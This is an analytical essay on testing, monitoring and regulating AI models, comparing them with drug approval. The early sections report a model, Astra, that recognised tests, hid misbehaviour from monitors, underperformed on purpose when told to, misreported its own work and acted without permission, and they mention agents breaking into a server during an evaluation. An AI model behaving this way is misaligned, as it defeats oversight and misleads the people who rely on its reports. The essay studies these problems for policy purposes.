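Replaying a conversation is harder when the model acts as well as talks. A developer can't let an untested model delete real files, so another program has to simulate the results of its actions. OpenAI did this with 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff. Its monitor flagged serious misbehaviour in 34 of Astra's runs and 73 of Sol's. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a test in 9.6% of runs, compared with 0.76% in the original traffic. OpenAI also asked another model to pick the real run from each pair, and that model chose Astra's simulated run 42.6% of the time. A rate of 50% would mean that it couldn't tell them apart.

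Astra still did better than Sol when OpenAI excluded tasks in which either model's reasoning showed awareness of being tested, which is some evidence that the improvement was real. The monitor flagged neither model at the highest severity level, which covers actions that form part of a broader harmful plan. By the rule of three, the upper limit on the rate of such actions is about 1 in 18,000 for tasks like these, if the monitor misses nothing. That limit may not apply to public use, because people will ask for different things.

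### Watching the model in use

No realistic number of tests will find a fault that occurs once in ten million requests, but a developer that monitors every request might. OpenAI monitors all of Astra's work that involves tools, inside the company and among its customers. Unlike drug side-effect reporting, this monitoring doesn't depend on a doctor noticing harm and filling in a form. The developer may also be able to stop a harmful action before it is complete.

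Screening for very rare events produces many false alarms, in AI as in medicine. Suppose a monitor catches 90% of the 120 harmful events a week and wrongly flags 1 in 1,000 of the other requests. Each week it would produce 108 correct flags and about 1.2 million false ones. Further checks could reduce the number of flags that people have to read, but each might also discard some real cases.

Monitors work better when they can read a model's reasoning as well as its actions, but that advantage may be shrinking. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra's reasoning is less likely than Sol's to reveal misbehaviour, and that Astra could perform badly on purpose without being caught when OpenAI instructed it to. In most of these tests, OpenAI told the model to evade the monitors, so the results show what Astra can do more than what it tends to do. Even so, OpenAI concludes that developers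 need auditing methods that don't rely on reading a model's reasoning.

### A model that failed its tests

Tests can still be useful when models can tell they are being tested. OpenAI confirmed on 28 September 2026 that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, according to Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*. The company had planned to launch the model in October. CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* says the model was more deceptive than the previous version, including in its accounts of what it had done. The model also sometimes went ahead without permission or tried to use outside tools when this could be unsafe. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying that safety involves a trade-off.

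Testing showed that the network was misreporting its work without anyone having to understand how it worked, which is what London would want testing to do. A failure is usually more informative than a pass, since a model that behaves well whenever it detects a test would also pass. The main exception is when a model misbehaves because it takes the situation to be unreal.

### Whether explanation comes back in

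Developers can replay conversations and monitor real use without knowing how a network works. But when they have to simulate a situation, they need to know whether the model behaved well because of circumstances it would also meet in use or because it detected the test. A higher pass rate can't distinguish between these causes.

Developers don't need to explain the whole network to investigate whether a model is reacting to being tested. They can use a probe to look for signs of test awareness that the model doesn't mention, then weaken that internal signal and repeat the test. Anthropic did this with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025 and found that misbehaviour increased in some cases. If it hadn't increased at all, the original result would have been more believable, though weakening a signal may also disrupt something else. To find out whether such methods work, researchers can build a model organism,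 which is a model trained to have a known hidden trait, and check whether the methods detect that trait.

Developers and outside evaluators are the ones who need an explanation here. A patient who asks a chatbot about her pills gains nothing from seeing a probe's output, any more than she would from knowing how researchers blinded the lithium trials. But she does need someone to have shown that the test results apply to her conversation.

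Developers also have a stronger reason to look for causes after a failure than drug companies do. A company whose drug fails a trial often abandons it, but a developer can retrain the model and test it again. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that OpenAI plans to investigate what caused the regression while it continues to refine the underlying model. A developer that skipped this investigation could keep retraining until a version passed. If ten new versions were all unsafe but each had a 10% chance of passing, the chance that at least one would pass would be 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. Retraining could also favour versions that are better at recognising the test. A developer that has found the cause can check whether retraining removed it.

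## Proposals to approve general-purpose models as drugs are approved

OpenAI chose to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra and would not have needed a regulator's approval to release it, whereas a drug company needs the FDA's approval before it can sell a drug. London compares AI with drugs to argue that doctors may use well-tested systems without an explanation. Others use the same comparison to argue that companies should have to prove a general-purpose model safe before they release it.

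### Hinton's two appeals to medicine

In October 2026 Hinton told the podcast *Smart Girl Dumb Questions* that nobody may simply make a new drug and sell it. "You have to convince the FDA," he said, which takes about a billion dollars' worth of work. Entrepreneur's *He Helped Create Modern AI* quotes him as calling such a process "the very least we should have for AI". In a Guardian interview quoted in Tom's Guide's *'We would have been better off never developing it'*, he said companies should give an independent authority "very good statistical evidence" that a model does more good than harm before they release it.

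Hinton's 2020 question about the surgeons is consistent with his new proposal, although the question seemed to favour unexplained AI and the proposal would restrict its release. In both, he treats measured results as the reason to use a system and doesn't ask anyone to explain a neural network. The patient who prefers the AI surgeon relies on somebody having measured its cure rate. Hinton's proposal specifies who should pay for the measurement and who should check it, and would require the measurement and the check before release.

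The proposal is harder to apply to human extinction, the harm that worries Hinton most. According to Financial Express' *‘Same as pharma’*, he has put the chance that AI leads to extinction within a few decades at 10–20%, which he acknowledges is a personal estimate. No trial can count extinctions the way a hospital counts cures, so a regulator would need other evidence, such as what a model can do or why it behaves as it does. The surgeon question gives no reason to think that statistics alone would be enough.

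Tom's Guide also quotes Hinton as calling it "foolish" to keep building AI before people have worked out how to coexist with it. Financial Express reports that he hasn't argued for a halt, although the remark sounds like a call for one. The remark was about machines smarter than people, so he may want approval for today's models and a halt before much more capable ones.

### What changes when a company has to ask first

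*Certified Safe* (2024), a detailed proposal for approving AI models, uses a 1937 disaster to explain why Congress began requiring companies to submit evidence of safety before selling a new drug. An American company tested a new liquid medicine for flavour, appearance and fragrance, then shipped 633 crates of it. The medicine contained a poisonous solvent, and more than 100 people died. Before Congress acted, companies could sell a drug without submitting such evidence, and the government had to discover any harm afterwards.

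A weakness of the 1938 law was that it let a company start selling a drug if the FDA didn't object before a deadline. When a company applied to sell thalidomide in the US, the FDA reviewer Frances Kelsey repeatedly found the evidence incomplete, which reset the deadline each time. The drug still wasn't on sale in the US when reports from Europe linked it to severe birth defects. Since 1962, a company has needed the FDA's explicit approval to sell a new drug.

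Hinton says technology companies want governments to treat AI as they treated thalidomide, letting companies release it and victims sue afterwards. The threat of lawsuits deters a company less when the possible damage is more than it could pay. Suppose a company would earn $2 billion from a model that has a 5% chance of causing $100 billion of damage, but could pay only $20 billion before going bankrupt. Its expected payment is 5% of $20 billion, or $1 billion, so it would expect to profit from releasing the model even though the expected damage is $5 billion.

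Under approval regulation, a company earns nothing from a model until the regulator approves it, so the company has a reason to pay for convincing tests and share information that only it has. The regulator can also reject a model whose risks the company would have accepted. The lawyer Andrew Tutt made an early version of this case in *An FDA for Algorithms* (2017), before large language models existed. He argued that criminal law and lawsuits would be inadequate for complex algorithms, and proposed a specialist federal agency that could keep unacceptably dangerous ones off the market.

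Requiring approval also creates bad incentives. A company may aim to pass the tests rather than make its model safe, which is a serious concern if models can distinguish tests from ordinary use. The regulator has a reason to be too cautious, because people blame it for approving something harmful but rarely notice what they lose when it delays something useful.

### When approval works

The political scientist Daniel Carpenter, who wrote a history of the FDA, examined the idea with Carson Ezell in *An FDA for AI?* (2024). They define approval regulation as a government licence that depends on a minimum of experiments, and conclude that simply copying it would suit advanced AI poorly. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safe before sale* (2023), which draws on interviews with 20 experts, is more favourable. It recommends that the most capable models require regulatory approval before sale, but says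 that approval works for drugs and devices under conditions these models don't yet meet.

Approval requires a definable product. For a language model, that could be the weights, the weights together with their safeguards, or the finished chatbot. The Ada Lovelace Institute proposes one approval for the underlying model and, in high-risk fields, another for each application built on it. This division is sensible, but approving each application would leave the same gaps as certifying one use at a time, and approving the underlying model would still require a test that doesn't depend on the use.

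Regulation at the point of sale also works only if the danger begins there. The Ada Lovelace Institute notes that pre-approval can work even for technology with many uses, because everyone agrees how the harm would come about and it starts when the product reaches consumers. AI can do harm before release. In July 2026, a group of OpenAI's agents broke into a server belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during one of OpenAI's own evaluations. Financial Express says the incident added urgency to Hinton's argument, but a check before release would not have prevented an attack during testing. Somebody could also steal a model's weights before the developer releases it.

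Some proposals therefore start before training. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests that companies should first have to notify the government before they train a very large model, later submit a risk assessment, and perhaps eventually obtain permission. Under *Certified Safe*, the regulator would authorise training and, during training, agree with the company on a list of requirements and an experiment to test each one. Similarly, the FDA can object before a company first gives a compound to people.

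The hardest condition to meet is that experiments can measure whether the product is good enough. Hinton's standard, more good than harm, amounts to this:

net benefit = total benefit from all uses − total ordinary harm − (probability of a disaster × its cost)

Suppose a model brings a billion people $100 of benefit each, after subtracting ordinary harm, for a total of $100 billion. If it has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a $100 trillion disaster, the expected cost is $100 billion and the net benefit is zero. The model would pass easily if the chance were 1 in 10,000 and fail badly if it were 1 in 100, but regulators have no test that can determine which probability is right. Carpenter and Ezell call this Knightian uncertainty, after the economist Frank Knight, who distinguished risks with known odds from dangers whose odds nobody can state.

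They also point out that AI can harm people other than its users. Lithium's side effects fall mainly on the patient, who can weigh them against the benefit. If someone uses a model to attack a hospital's computers, the victims may never have used it. This strengthens the case for letting a regulator refuse approval, because the victims had no chance to consent. It also makes an ordinary trial less useful, since following only the model's users would miss the harm.

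Few companies can afford to build the most capable AI models, which makes these models easier to regulate by approval. *Certified Safe* proposes covering any model trained with more than a set amount of computation. A regulator could review a handful of applicants closely if it had the staff, but most people who know how to test these models work in the AI industry. The FDA, by comparison, has about 18,000 employees and an $8 billion budget.

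Carpenter and Ezell leave open the possibility of approval and suggest that governments could learn from other kinds of AI regulation while evaluation methods improve. This approach seems right for a standard as broad as Hinton's, though a regulator could start sooner with dangers it can already test for.

### The rival designs of 2026

In June 2026, days after Anthropic launched two models, the US government placed them under export controls because researchers had bypassed a safeguard. Anthropic shut the models down worldwide for 19 days and said there had been no rules or protocol for restoring access. This gave AI companies a reason to want a more predictable process.

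Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, proposed an approval system for general-purpose AI models on 14 July. He based it on FINRA, a private, industry-funded body that polices American stockbrokers under a government agency's supervision. The heads of Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI endorsed the plan within a day, according to TechCentral, a South African news site. In June, Dario Amodei of Anthropic had argued for a federal agency like the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), with legal power to block unsafe models. The table compares the two designs with three existing arrangements.

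| Design | Who tests | What they test | Who can block a release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hassabis's standards body | The body's experts, paid for by AI companies | Cyber, biological and deceptive capabilities | Nobody at first; later, a model would have to pass before release in the US |
| Amodei's agency | In aviation, the manufacturer, with the agency checking | Requirements that the agency would set | The agency |
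| Executive Order 14409 | A government group led by the National Security Agency | Criteria that the government keeps secret | Nobody under the order itself |
| White House Accord | The companies' own teams and outside auditors | The capabilities of the companies' models | Only the company |
| EU AI Act | The developer, though the European Commission can run its own tests | Risks on a large scale, such as help with weapons | The Commission, once the model is on the market |

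Under Hassabis's plan, AI companies would fund the body that examines them. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* compares this with credit-rating agencies, whose clients paid for the ratings that lost the public's trust in the 2008 financial crisis. FINRA tries to prevent this conflict of interest by giving public representatives a majority on its board, and Hassabis also wants a mostly independent board. The article goes further, proposing that companies be allowed to pay for shared testing tools but not for the work of defining "safe". This is a better safeguard than a board majority alone, because whoever defines "safe" decides which results count as a pass.

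Amodei's comparison with aviation has a different problem. Aircraft engineers know which loads a wing must bear, so the FAA can require a test well beyond the largest load they expect. Aircraft certification relies on the same kind of knowledge as structural engineering, which is London's example of a science that can explain its predictions. Nobody knows which tests would put a language model under the equivalent of its greatest load, so in this respect it is more like a drug than an aeroplane.

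*Certified Safe* cites the FAA's record of two deaths in American commercial aviation from 2010 to 2024. That record ended in January 2025, when a collision near Washington killed 67 people. The record also excludes the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes abroad in 2018 and 2019, which killed 346. The FAA had let Boeing employees do much of the work of certifying that aircraft. Flying is still very safe, but a regulator with full legal power can fail if it leaves too much of the checking to the company.

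In June, President Trump ordered officials to design a system in which developers give the government access to new models for up to 30 days before release (Executive Order 14409). De Mooy (2026) explains in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* that participation is voluntary because an executive order can't create a licensing system without a law authorizing it. But a company has reason to cooperate if the government can use export controls against it. De Mooy suggests that companies probably calculated that they would lose more by resisting than by complying.

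The White House Accord, which Trump and six technology companies signed on 29 September, relies on self-regulation. Trump called it morally binding, but it has no legal force. *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026), from the Czech news site iDNES.cz, reports that the companies have since promised to set up internal teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. An independent committee is due to meet by 31 January 2027 to assess whether they are complying. This arrangement lets outsiders criticise a company but not stop it from releasing a model.

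In October Trump also created a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reported that the force had told AI companies to report incidents. Incident reports resemble the side-effect reports that drug companies file after a drug is approved, but not the approval itself.

The EU has the strongest legal powers in the table, apart from the agency that Amodei has only proposed. Article 55 of the AI Act, which Libnanews' *AI* summarises, requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them, including by deliberately trying to make them fail. Developers must also reduce the risks they find, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties with fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million,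 whichever is higher. It can also order a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. But developers don't need the Commission's approval before release, so its powers are more like those to recall drugs than to license them.

A binding American system would need an act of Congress. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) argues that licensing the most advanced models would be constitutional, so the larger obstacle may be political. Trump opposes binding rules, and his former AI adviser Sriram Krishnan said before the Hassabis plan appeared that "there will not be an FDA for AI". After the November elections, Wiblin wrote in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* that an AI bill could probably get the 60 Senate votes it would need to pass. He thinks it would be hard to get the 67 Senate votes and 290 House votes needed to override a veto. He expects more support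 for narrower measures, such as protecting model weights from theft and making companies report incidents to Congress.

### Objections and replies

Drug approval costs less than Hinton's billion dollars suggests. In 2020 Olivier Wouters and colleagues estimated the median cost of bringing a new drug to market at $985 million, but that included research and the cost of drugs that failed. The Ada Lovelace Institute puts the cost of a multi-stage clinical trial in the tens of millions. *Certified Safe* says the most capable models of 2024 cost over $100 million to train and projects that one could cost $1 billion by 2027. A $20 million review would add 20% to a training cost of $100 million and 2% to one of $1 billion.

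Delay is a more serious problem. FDA reviewers have 6 to 10 months to decide on a new drug. If a developer finished a new model every four months, two more would be ready before a ten-month review of the first had ended. Hassabis and the executive order both allow at most 30 days, which is enough to test what a model can do but not how it affects people. The clinic trial in Kenya took 12 weeks just to enrol its patients. A regulator that wants something like a drug trial would have to let a limited group use the model, and monitor the results, before allowing wider release.

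*Domestic frontier AI regulation* replies that companies already assess the risks of large training runs, so sharing their assessments with a government would add little work. That is a good answer to concerns about paperwork, but it doesn't account for the work of running experiments that a company would not otherwise have run.

High costs can also protect large companies from competition. The Ada Lovelace Institute warns that drug regulation tends to favour big firms and that AI rules could too. Hassabis would exempt start-ups and academic systems, which works as long as dangerous models are expensive to build. De Mooy points out that better algorithms and cheap additional training can give a model new abilities without pushing it over a computation threshold. An exemption based only on size would therefore become less safe over time. She suggests using computation to decide which models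 to examine first, and also testing for dangerous abilities.

AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* lists capture, in which an industry gains control of its regulator, as one practical challenge of FDA-style rules. The FDA hasn't solved this problem. According to the Ada Lovelace Institute, about a quarter of FDA advisory committee members had conflicts of interest over a five-year period, but the agency needed their expertise, so it regularly waived the rule that should have excluded them. An AI regulator would depend on industry experts even more.

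Critics also object that nobody has agreed on an endpoint for safety. Writers for the Council on Foreign Relations say there is no settled science for assessing these models, and that a certificate issued on one date is a poor guide to a system that keeps changing. Supporters of approval answer that a developer could submit a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Nuclear plant operators already have to do this. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) treats how to justify a release as an unsolved problem, partly because developers don't know what will happen once other people use the model.

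Safety cases are harder to make for some models than for others. Joshua Clymer and colleagues explained in 2024 that the simplest argument is that a model is incapable of causing a catastrophe. A regulator can check this fairly directly by having experts try to make the model do something dangerous. If a model is capable of causing a catastrophe, the developer has to show instead that its safeguards would prevent one or that the model wouldn't use that ability. Behavioural tests are weaker evidence for the last claim if the model can recognise them, so the regulator may need to know what is happening inside the network.

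The history of drug regulation suggests that AI regulation should start before every measurement is ready. American law began requiring evidence of drugs' safety 24 years before it required evidence that they worked, and the FDA's demands helped to shape modern clinical trials. An AI regulator could begin by testing models' cyber and biological capabilities. Approval would then mean only that a model had passed those tests, not that it did more good than harm, and the regulator should require the developer to say so clearly.

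The executive order's criteria are also secret, so a company can't prepare to meet them or challenge a decision it doesn't understand. Some secrecy is reasonable, because a description of how a model helped testers break into a power station would also help attackers, and a developer could train its model on published test questions. But De Mooy says export rules have long used published thresholds while the government kept its assessment methods classified. The government could publish the abilities that trigger a review, the possible outcomes and how to appeal without publishing the tests.

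De Mooy also wants companies to be free to release a model if the review period ends without a decision. The 1938 drug law had the same rule for new drugs, and it nearly allowed thalidomide onto the US market. Her proposal makes sense for a voluntary review with secret criteria, because an unlimited delay would have no legal basis. An agency with published standards and an appeal process could reasonably require explicit approval, as the FDA does.

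None of these changes would give an American regulator control over models that companies release elsewhere. Hassabis wants his tests to apply to every advanced model sold in the US, but TechCentral notes that he doesn't explain how to make Chinese developers submit theirs. A government could stop American companies from offering an unapproved Chinese model as a service, but if the developer had published the weights, anyone who had downloaded a copy could keep running it.

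A country can largely protect its people from a harmful drug by refusing to approve it. Thalidomide harmed thousands of children abroad, but *Certified Safe* counts only 17 affected births in the US, where pharmacies never sold it. Refusing to approve an AI model protects a country less, because someone abroad can use that model to attack its computers. Requiring approval would still reduce the risk from American models, and requiring good security before training would make them harder to steal. Governments would need an international agreement to address the remaining risk. Constantin (2026), in *‘We’re creating alien beings’*, reports that Hinton has joined 400 scientists in calling for a global body to contain AI.
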